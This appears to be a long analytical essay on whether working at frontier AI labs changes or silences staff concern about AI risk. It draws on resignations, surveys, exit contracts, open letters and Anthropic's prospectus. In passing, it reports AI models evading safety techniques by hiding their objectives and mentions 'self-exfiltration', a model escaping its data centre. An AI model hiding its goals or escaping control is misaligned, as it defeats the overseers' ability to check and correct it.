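Zarkesh attributes his bias to identity and colleagues, whereas Vendrov points to both greed and fear. Being frightened of a technology and excited by the money may paralyse someone without reassuring them, so that they stop thinking about the question and keep the estimate they already had. If Vendrov is right that this mood has spread across the Bay Area, a researcher who quits a lab but stays in San Francisco is still exposed to it.

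Vendrov also argues that people at Anthropic will generally do whatever increases its power, as long as they do not look like the bad guys, or at least look no worse than Altman. He thinks they want to look good to themselves, each other and the thinkers they admire, as well as to outsiders. This is close to Zarkesh's idea that a low opinion of rivals makes it easier to live with one's own work. Vendrov accepts that many individuals at Anthropic are wholeheartedly trying to do good. His essay relies on three-year-old memories and is partly invented, including a scene in a tent at the Burning Man festival where the founders decide to start the company.

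### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when people more senior than Coxon issued similar warnings. The largest group of departures over safety came in 2024, when OpenAI lost much of the staff it had hired to prepare for very powerful AI.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left | Stated reason or later view |
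|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Alignment researcher for three years | February 2024 | Came to think OpenAI was more like the builders of the *Titanic* than the Apollo programme |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher and forecaster from 2022 | April 2024 | Lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human level |
| Jan Leike | Co-led the team working on the alignment of superintelligence | May 2024 | Safety had taken second place to new products |
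| Miles Brundage | Policy researcher from 2018, later senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI | October 2024 | No lab was ready, and he wanted to be more independent |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher for four years | November 2024 | Frightened by the pace of AI development |

None of the five said that working at OpenAI had made him less worried about AI. For Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike, the main change was a loss of trust in the company. Kokotajlo also came to expect powerful AI much sooner. Before joining OpenAI, he thought AI might match people at most tasks around 2050. By June 2024, he thought there was a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2027, and a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He had also refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, though he expected this to cost him equity that made up most of his family's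 wealth.

Kokotajlo became more worried because his forecasting job required him to look closely at how fast the models were improving. A lab job can therefore strengthen a researcher's concern by giving them better information. But like Coxon, he is publicly known because he became worried enough to leave.

Brundage's account is the closest to what Zarkesh wrote two years later. He said that he wanted to be less biased, and that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He also thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from industry because of financial conflicts of interest. He wrote that he had tried to be impartial but was sure there had been some bias. He did not say whether it had affected his views on the danger of AI, the merits of OpenAI or the best way to regulate both.

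Leike had reasons for frustration besides his view of the risk. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and his team had struggled to get enough computing power. These conflicts may have led him to judge the company more harshly than a neutral observer would. But his team's difficulty getting computing power is also direct evidence about what OpenAI valued, and he could see it better than any outsider.

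Researchers who lost faith in one lab did not necessarily lose faith in all of them. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who led Leike's team with him, left in the same week and said he was confident that the company would build advanced AI safely. A month later he announced a new company whose only product would be a safe superintelligence. Adler stayed outside the labs, and by November 2026 he was telling Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

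### Staff who expect little bias or have become more hopeful

Joe Carlsmith recorded his views on AI risk before working at Anthropic could influence them. In 2021, while at Open Philanthropy, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent the following year. In the autumn of 2025, just before he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, he wrote that AI had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future.

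He thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He did not think Anthropic or any other company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and he believed that a wiser and better-coordinated world would not let any of them build it. He also expected to be much more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic. If he came to see the job as a mistake, he hoped he would admit it and leave.

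Carlsmith accepted that the job could distort his judgement. He thought Anthropic might be something of an echo chamber and that people in general absorb the opinions around them. He planned to keep in touch with people who held a variety of views, and to live so that he could afford to leave. He had also agreed terms that let him keep writing publicly about AI. But he refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views, because he didn't think he had strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions.

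That refusal is reasonable, because a researcher who rules out agreeing with new colleagues also rules out learning from them. A change in Carlsmith's views would therefore not by itself show that Anthropic had biased him. A change would be easier to notice, though, because he has recorded how dangerous he thinks AI is, how good he thinks the lab is and what might make him resign. The record is weakest on his estimate of the risk, which he gives only as double digits, so it would not reveal a fall from 60 per cent to 15.

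Another Anthropic employee, who owns equity and has pledged half of it to charity, felt sure that the equity contributed only a tiny fraction of their total bias. They had argued inside the company for things that would be commercially costly and had not noticed the value of their shares affecting those decisions. They did take other influences seriously, including their social environment, the security and status of the job, the wish not to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know.

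Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions. The employee agreed that this was a risk and that outsiders were entitled to be sceptical. Failing to notice one's own motivated reasoning is weak evidence of its absence. The employee's list of influences is more persuasive than the denial, because people have little to gain by admitting that status and friendship bias them. The list also fits the evidence on desk neighbours at Google and on assigned roles in the mock Supreme Court.

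The employee may be right about everyday decisions but wrong about a much larger one. Arguing for a costly safety test could reduce the value of an employee's equity by a fraction of a per cent, while arguing for Anthropic to stop building frontier models could remove most of it. Few employees have faced a decision like that, so most can't know from experience how they would react.

Some lab researchers say that the evidence has made them more hopeful. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*, Leike wrote that he was encouraged by newer models' better behaviour in alignment tests. He had worked at Anthropic for a year and a half by then, and a critic could point out that he had an interest in judging his own team's work favourably.

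However, Leike was already optimistic before he joined Anthropic. In December 2022, while still at OpenAI, he wrote an essay explaining his optimism about that company's approach to alignment. He later resigned and publicly criticised OpenAI, so his hopes for the science did not stop him from losing trust in his employer. Hubinger also worked at Anthropic, had the same financial interest as Leike and could see much of the same evidence, but in September 2026 he was still warning that the company was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

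Alex Turner's change of mind began before he worked at a lab. As a doctoral student he proved theorems about the conditions under which AI systems would tend to seek power, and other researchers used them to argue that advanced AI would be dangerous. In 2022 he began publishing criticisms of the reasoning behind such arguments. By March 2024, when he was working at Google DeepMind, he was arguing that many common arguments for extinction risk from AI were wrong. Anyone who compared only his student papers with his views at DeepMind might wrongly attribute the change to the company.

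### People who change without noticing or saying so

All these accounts depend on memory, which tends to hide changes of mind. In *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986), the political scientist Gregory Markus studied Americans who had given their opinions on political issues in 1973 and again in 1982, when interviewers also asked what they had thought nine years earlier. He found that the opinions people remembered holding were closer to their current opinions than to the answers they had given in 1973.

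A researcher whose estimate of AI risk fell from 30 per cent to 10 over several years at a lab might sincerely remember having always thought it was about 10. One early Anthropic employee has written that he joined in 2021 because he thought it an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and that he has continued to think so. He may be right, but he would probably say the same if his reasons had changed completely. People who leave can remember their doubts as older and stronger than they were.

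This objection applies less to Zarkesh and Clark because they reported a change. But people who leave an organisation can easily come to tell a different kind of story, in which they once failed to see the truth and now see it clearly. Zarkesh's conversations with outsiders may have helped him form such a story.

The accounts from Anthropic come from about a dozen people, at a company with 5,300 employees. They are also unrepresentative, because people are much more likely to write about their views after a dramatic change or when somebody challenges them. Suppose 500 employees were very worried about AI when they joined. Over the next few years, 200 of them gradually become calmer, while 20 become so alarmed that they resign, and 5 of those publish letters. The letters would give readers the impression that working at a lab makes people more worried, although ten times as many people became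 calmer.

None of the people who left Anthropic or OpenAI described losing a serious fear of extinction while they worked there. This change could be common and still go unreported, because a researcher who has become comfortable has little reason to resign and may not remember having been more afraid.

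## Are lab staff less worried about AI than outsiders?

People who become less worried about AI while working at a lab rarely write about it, but a survey can reach them. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that both groups expected rapid progress, and that staff expected much more.

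| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own working time that AI will be able to cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The two middle rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work.

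People estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks started with everyday emails and included the Nobel-level discovery. None of these questions is about catastrophe, and someone who expects AI to be capable of such a discovery by 2030 may welcome or fear that prospect.

Growing more confident that powerful AI is coming can also hide a change in how dangerous someone thinks it is. Suppose an outsider sees a 40 per cent chance that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will exist by 2030, and a 20 per cent chance that such an AI would cause one. The outsider's overall estimate is 8 per cent. A lab employee who puts those chances at 90 and 10 per cent has a slightly higher overall estimate, 9 per cent, despite thinking powerful AI is half as dangerous. If these were one person's views before and after joining a lab, a survey that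 asked only for the overall estimate would miss nearly all of the change.

Anthropic's question about unemployment came closest to measuring concern. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Staff expect AI to do far more of their work than the other group does, so they probably expect more unemployment too. This is some evidence that they don't play down every bad consequence of AI. But an employee can predict mass unemployment without doubting the company's safety work, and the prediction also implies that the company's product is capable.

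In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans directly about their fears of AI. Of these, 64 per cent feared that it would cause job losses and 56 per cent feared that people would come to depend on it for thinking. We would learn more about lab staff's concern by asking them the same question than by asking them about Nobel prizes.

### Who answered Anthropic's survey

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the US adults through an opt-in online panel, while Anthropic polled its own staff internally. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, lists other differences. The public could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 per cent did, depending on the question. The analysis excludes them. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". If the "don't knows" counted as people who did not expect a Nobel-level discovery, the public's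 39 per cent would fall to between 31 and 34 per cent. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the original 39 per cent rose to 44 per cent. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 52 percentage points.

Nonresponse would matter more in a survey about catastrophe. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Roughly a quarter of the workforce therefore took part, or somewhat more if the company was smaller in August. About 1,214 respondents expected a Nobel-level discovery. The true share would be 23 per cent if all the employees who did not answer disagreed, and 98 per cent if they all agreed.

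The real figure is probably near 91, because people's opinions of Nobel prizes give them little reason to skip a poll. Employees might skip one about whether their employer is endangering the world. Those who have lost faith in the company may not trust an internal poll to be anonymous, and those who have stopped thinking about the danger may not want to start again.

The respondents also came from every department, and a salesperson or lawyer at Anthropic counts as much in these averages as someone who studies misalignment. A 91 per cent figure for staff therefore does not describe researchers specifically, let alone those who were already aware of AI risk when they joined.

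### Companies and universities

Surveys of AI researchers ask about risk, and a few compare people by employer. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had recently published papers to take a survey for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). About 7.6 per cent started the survey, and 4,260 people (4.3 per cent) gave usable answers. Of these, 77 per cent worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government.

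Researchers at companies were more likely than those in other sectors to agree that "members of the public worry too much about the risks of AI". This resembles the gap between industry and university toxicologists, and it is the survey's clearest sign that people in industry are less worried. However, someone may agree because they think the risks are small, or because they think the public worries about the wrong ones. Researchers in all sectors were about equally likely to say that most people do not understand AI's potential risks.

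O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Company researchers named hype and jobs more often than university researchers did (7 per cent against 4 for hype, and 9 against 7 for jobs). Almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2 per cent of university researchers. Across the whole sample, 3.4 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment and control.

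O'Donovan and colleagues do not list existential risk among the differences they found between sectors, but their survey was poorly suited to detecting one. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question, at most about 850 worked outside universities and research organisations. At a rate of 3.4 per cent, about 29 of them would have named existential risk, so a difference of one percentage point between sectors could easily be due to chance.

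Researchers' answers about their single greatest worry are also weak evidence of how likely they think a disaster is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still name misinformation, because it is already happening.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent). They were also more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, though these may have been different people within the same group. High expectations of AI therefore go with both more fear of it and more enthusiasm for building it, so the Anthropic staff who expect so much of AI could lean either way.

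In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, about 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about 39 per cent of those at private companies. The question measured trust in the industry, and two people can disagree about that while giving the same probability of catastrophe.

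Both surveys cover far more companies than the frontier labs. An engineer who builds fraud detection for a bank works in industry, but doesn't own shares in Anthropic or have colleagues who talk about AI causing human extinction.

### Surveys that reached safety researchers at labs

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed a more relevant group. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 of them (38 per cent) replied. They included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Bensinger's own institute and two university research centres, as well as people who had recently left OpenAI.

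For one question, respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median estimate was 30 per cent and the mean was 40 per cent. For the other, they estimated the chance of the same loss resulting from a lack of technical safety research, and the median was 20 per cent.

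Bensinger's survey had the groups needed to compare people inside a lab, people who had left one and people who had never joined, but its 44 answers were split across seven groups, or about six per group. The answers also ranged from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. If one person in a group of six had answered 90 per cent instead of 10, the group's average would have risen by 13 points. The survey is much more useful as a record of how worried the field was in 2021 than as a way to rank employers.

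In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about safety practices that labs should follow to 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Almost all agreed that labs should assess a model's risks before releasing it, test it for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit it. On average, the lab staff agreed with the statements more strongly than the academics and the people from civil society did.

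That is the opposite of what critics of the labs would predict. It may be partly because Schuett and colleagues chose leading experts, and those at labs were likely to work on safety or policy. Some of the labs were also already doing some of what the statements described, so agreeing committed their staff to little. A harder test would be whether staff still wanted a safety practice when it would delay a launch and cut the value of their shares. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back work on tools for slowing AI development, but there is no matching group of outsiders to compare them with.

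### The comparison group can reverse the answer

AI Impacts, a research group with an interest in existential risk, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at major AI conferences. In 2023 it asked 2,778 of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent.

Lab researchers can seem more or less worried than others depending on the comparison group. Suppose a new survey found that the typical safety researcher at a frontier lab put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent. A journalist could cite the 5 per cent from AI Impacts and write that lab researchers are three times as worried as their peers, or cite the 30 per cent from Bensinger's survey and write that working at a lab halves a safety researcher's concern. Both comparisons would use answers to different questions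 from different years, and Bensinger's group included lab staff. Even if the questions were worded identically, the two comparisons could easily point in opposite directions.

The public is a third comparison, and the result depends on the question asked. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9 per cent of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public in an earlier British government survey. By that measure, researchers are much less worried. But a 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, as described by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that 41 per cent of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, against 21 per cent of the public. Members of the public more often had mixed or indistinct views. The first measure can therefore miss worry among researchers, because someone who sees a great danger and an even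 greater benefit will say that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Testing the claim that labs make risk-aware researchers less worried requires comparing those who joined a lab with those who did not. If a lab recruits heavily among people who fear AI, its staff could still be more worried than a typical computer science department even if every one of those recruits lost half their concern.

### Why one survey cannot show a change

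Even with the right outsiders for comparison, a survey on a single date would show only that the two groups differ, not whether the job caused the difference. Surveying Anthropic's staff would reveal little about the job's effects because most of them joined recently. The company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82 per cent of its staff in September 2026 had joined since then. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic's staff largely hold the views they arrived with.

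Comparing new employees with long-serving ones would not show whether working at the company changes people's views, because the company hired different kinds of people in different years. Samuel Marks's remark about senior staff is hard to interpret for the same reason. Surveying the whole company again in 2027 would not be enough either, because the staff would have changed by then, and that alone could change the answers.

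Nobody seems to have published results from asking people the same questions about AI risk before and after they joined a lab. Researchers have followed AI experts over time for other purposes. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the respondents to AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016. The group's forecast of when there would be an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076. The sample was so small that the shift could have been due to chance. The result also covers only when powerful AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be or whether anyone had changed jobs.

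*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger project, a panel known as LEAP, whose members have been making forecasts about AI in repeated waves since June 2025. The early waves covered AI progress, adoption and use in science. The experts in one wave included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 97 think-tank researchers and 57 people from industry. Some of the 220 outside industry will presumably take jobs at labs, and their earlier answers would then be on file.

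Few of the 220 would join a lab, though. If 5 per cent did each year, that would be 11 people. If individual estimates of the probability of catastrophe typically move up or down by 15 percentage points over a year for all sorts of reasons, the average change among 11 people would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 15/√11, or about 4.5 points. A real fall of 5 points would then be hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 new recruits, the standard error would be about 1 point, and the same fall would be obvious. Anthropic has hired thousands of people since 2024 and could have asked each of them for an estimate on their first day.

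A study would still need to compare the recruits' answers with those of outsiders surveyed on the same dates. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. Anyone who joined a lab between the two surveys and moved their forecast 13 years earlier would have changed their view as much as the field did.

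## Do lab staff say less in public than they believe?

Without before-and-after surveys, outsiders mostly judge how worried lab staff are by their public statements. Mara, the hypothetical researcher who stopped giving interviews, would have looked calmer to them from her first year on without being any less worried. If many real researchers are like her, a lab will seem to have reduced its staff's concern when it has only led them to say less in public.

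### Why a worried researcher may keep quiet

According to a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, managers at large companies tend to let staff talk to journalists or go on podcasts if they trust them not to say anything that could become a damaging headline. The communications department often insists on the right to edit a podcast, and the hosts agree because they want to interview other people from the same lab. Staff can still say fairly alarming things, but jargon is safer. A researcher might say "self-exfiltration" to mean that a model could escape from the data centre, which other experts will understand but most listeners won't.

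The DeepMind researcher tries to say only true things in interviews and to avoid topics where they can't say anything worthwhile. They admit that someone who took an interview as the researcher's full opinion might draw the wrong conclusions. They think audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back.

In this account, a researcher who goes too far in public will probably lose permission to give interviews, not their job. The bigger worry is that if safety staff embarrass the company, senior managers may start to see all of them as troublemakers and stop listening to them about important decisions. The DeepMind researcher thinks internal memos and chat channels are better places to be blunt, so staff may speak more bluntly at work than they do on podcasts.

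A critic of the labs replied that companies use their alignment researchers to justify carrying on. A researcher who talks hopefully about technical ideas, but never mentions wishing that everyone would stop, leaves listeners thinking that the scientists have things under control. The critic thinks a researcher who has to hide that wish to keep the job should quit and say why. Who is right depends largely on how much influence researchers gain by staying silent, which outsiders cannot measure.

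Sometimes people are afraid without any particular threat in mind. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly at both, though less at DeepMind. At one point the researcher hardly cared about staying at OpenAI but was still scared of making someone angry enough to fire them.

Confidentiality and loyalty also discourage staff from speaking publicly. A researcher may be worried by a test on an unreleased model but not be allowed to describe the test. They can still state their conclusion, but a warning without evidence is easy to dismiss, so they may not bother. Someone who thinks their lab is the most careful one is also reluctant to say anything its rivals could quote against it.

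### OpenAI's exit contracts

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements permanently barred former employees from criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its share sales. It gave some of them only a week to decide whether to sign.

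Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024, because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to the *New York Times*, and he estimated it made up around 85 per cent of his family's wealth. His posts about the decision on a public forum helped reveal the contracts.

The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company papers, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, so Kokotajlo could keep the equity he had expected to lose. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released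 people who had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

The contracts make OpenAI's record before May 2024 hard to interpret. Former employees who had signed would not criticise the company and could not explain why, so outsiders could not distinguish them from those who were content. A former employee might have grown more worried over the years without anyone hearing about it.

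Anthropic had used some non-disparagement agreements too. In July 2024 it said former employees were free to disclose them and that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had worked or still worked at OpenAI (New York Post, 2024). According to The Hill, they complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

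They wanted the labs to make four promises:

- to stop using agreements that prevent people from criticising a company over risk
- to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts
- to let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

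OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems.

Six of the letter's 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Those four evidently thought something was wrong and that it was unsafe to say so under their own names, even after the company had withdrawn its exit contracts. But they were a tiny part of OpenAI's staff, so the letter can't show how many of their colleagues felt the same.

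### What the law protects

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. Under it, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

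SB 53's protection is narrower than what "A Right to Warn" called for. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a safety evaluator qualifies, but an engineer who trains models and notices the same problem may not. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. It also covers only information about a specific danger, so it doesn't protect a researcher for saying that no company should be building superintelligence.

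Federal securities law also bars companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements had broken this rule. The law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. This has covered Anthropic's staff since November 2026, so a researcher there who believed the company had misled investors about a known danger could report it with legal protection.

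### Speaking around a stock market listing

Securities law can also make staff more cautious. A company preparing to list may not promote its shares outside the official documents, and an employee's careless remark about its prospects could cause legal trouble. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, it used a legal exemption that allows only a bare notice. It gave the type of share, said the number and price were not yet set, and stated that the notice was not an offer to sell. Lawyers usually advise companies to remain careful until 25 days after trading begins, which for Anthropic means mid-December.

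None of this forbids anyone from warning that AI could kill people. But "our next model will be dangerously powerful" is both a warning and a claim about the product, and an employee who isn't a lawyer may find it simpler to say nothing. The limits did not stop Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks from making their public statements about extinction in September, between the draft filing and the listing.

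The listing also created a more lasting legal risk for researchers who talk to outsiders. News of alarming behaviour in an unreleased model might move Anthropic's share price. If a researcher tells an outsider who then trades on it, that could lead to an insider-trading investigation, as well as any breach of confidentiality.

### Carlsmith's terms

Before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith agreed to get the company's approval for public writing specifically about his work there, such as the document that describes how Claude should behave. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also planned to keep the communications staff informally updated on his writing about AI.

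These terms are much looser than the interview rules the DeepMind researcher described, but Carlsmith still expected some obstacles to speaking publicly. He thought informal social pressure could affect what he wrote. He also expected readers to scrutinise his opinions differently because of his employer, which might make him less inclined to speak at all. He would learn things he could not repeat, and he would be busy. If he could no longer do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

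He did not promise to object publicly every time he disagreed with Anthropic. He thought that a leading company's warnings carry unusual weight and that Anthropic should choose carefully when to use them. A very worried person could accept that reason for restraint, but it is also convenient for the company, since there will nearly always be a case for saving the warning until later.

### More than 1,100 signatures

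On 28 July 2026, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, the largest public statement of concern by lab staff. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk capabilities would then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development.

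In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the signatory list from the first day. It has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison reports that the total had reached 1,324 by early August. Not all of the signers are researchers, and they include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Several had already taken the danger seriously for years, including Carlsmith, Hubinger and Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had also signed "A Right to Warn".

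The number of signatories counts against the idea that labs keep worried staff silent, but signing did not require anyone to defy their employer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said it did so because its own research on AI speeding up AI development pointed to the need for such tools.

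The request was also mild. The signers did not ask any company to slow down now, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter's language as careful and slightly vague. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan they didn't want a pause. Nate Soares criticised the letter for "softpedaling" and assumed that every company's communications team had fought over the wording. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Soares in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, and that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

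Some signers held stronger views than those in the letter. Jacob Coxon signed while he worked at Anthropic and resigned six weeks later over the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment with his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Both commented publicly while working for a company that was racing. But only 70 of the 1,134 first-day signers left a public comment, so for most of them the shared text is the only evidence of their views.

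A joint letter can also reveal opinions that people had been keeping to themselves. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a group's behaviour can depend on how many others each person needs to see act before joining in. Suppose 100 researchers all want a slowdown. One will say so unprompted, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up speaking. Now suppose the researcher who needed one colleague needs two instead. The first researcher speaks and nobody follows, though the group's beliefs are the same. Organisers can avoid this by collecting names privately and publishing them together, so that nobody has to go first.

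### What a missing signature means

Most lab staff did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's estimates that 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening. Trask divided the number of signatures from each company by its headcount on LinkedIn.

Signing rates can differ between labs even when beliefs don't, so a fivefold gap doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are five times as worried as Google DeepMind's. Suppose half the staff at each of two labs agree with a letter. At the first, the chief executive has signed, and a fifth of those who agree add their names. At the second, staff are unsure what their managers think, and only one in 25 of those who agree signs. The signing rate would be 10 per cent at the first lab and 2 per cent at the second.

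People who didn't sign may also have thought the risk was small, opposed the wording, doubted that Washington would act, or never opened the message. The 267 anonymous signers are more informative, because they agreed with the letter but did not want their names on it, even though two of the largest employers supported it. They made up 24 per cent of first-day signers, whereas 46 per cent of those who signed "A Right to Warn" were anonymous. Signing that letter meant criticising one's employer, which is presumably more frightening than joining one's chief executive in a request to the government, so the lower share doesn't prove that labs have become more open.

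The October 2025 statement on superintelligence was a harder test of lab staff's independence, because it called for a ban on something that several labs were openly trying to build. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement. Over 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. Their signatures are better evidence of independence than any on the 2026 letter, but far fewer lab employees signed the statement than the letter.

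Carlsmith was not on the list when a reader asked him about it, shortly after he announced his move to Anthropic. He supported the right kind of global prohibition, and had just written that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. But he was unsure what sort of public support a technology should need before it could go ahead, and wanted to think that through first. Using the list to sort lab staff into worried and unworried would have wrongly counted him as unworried.

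The DeepMind researcher who described the interview rules had earlier said they would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly asked the world to shut down every lab, including their own. That guess may still be right. *Pacing the Frontier* drew more than 1,000 people, but it made a request that almost everyone in the industry could accept.

### What Anthropic told investors

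Before Anthropic published its prospectus, a writer in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) wondered how the company's lawyers would word the risk of ending civilisation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives their length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

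Anthropic gave investors what Mills calls the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings. It told them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. It also warned that it might become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because they had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

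Readers who already knew what Anthropic's staff thought were less impressed by the company's S-1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to give up money for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

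| Subject | Anthropic's prospectus | Anthropic's staff in their own names |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | AI could pose existential risks | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, and Hubinger puts the chance that it kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 |
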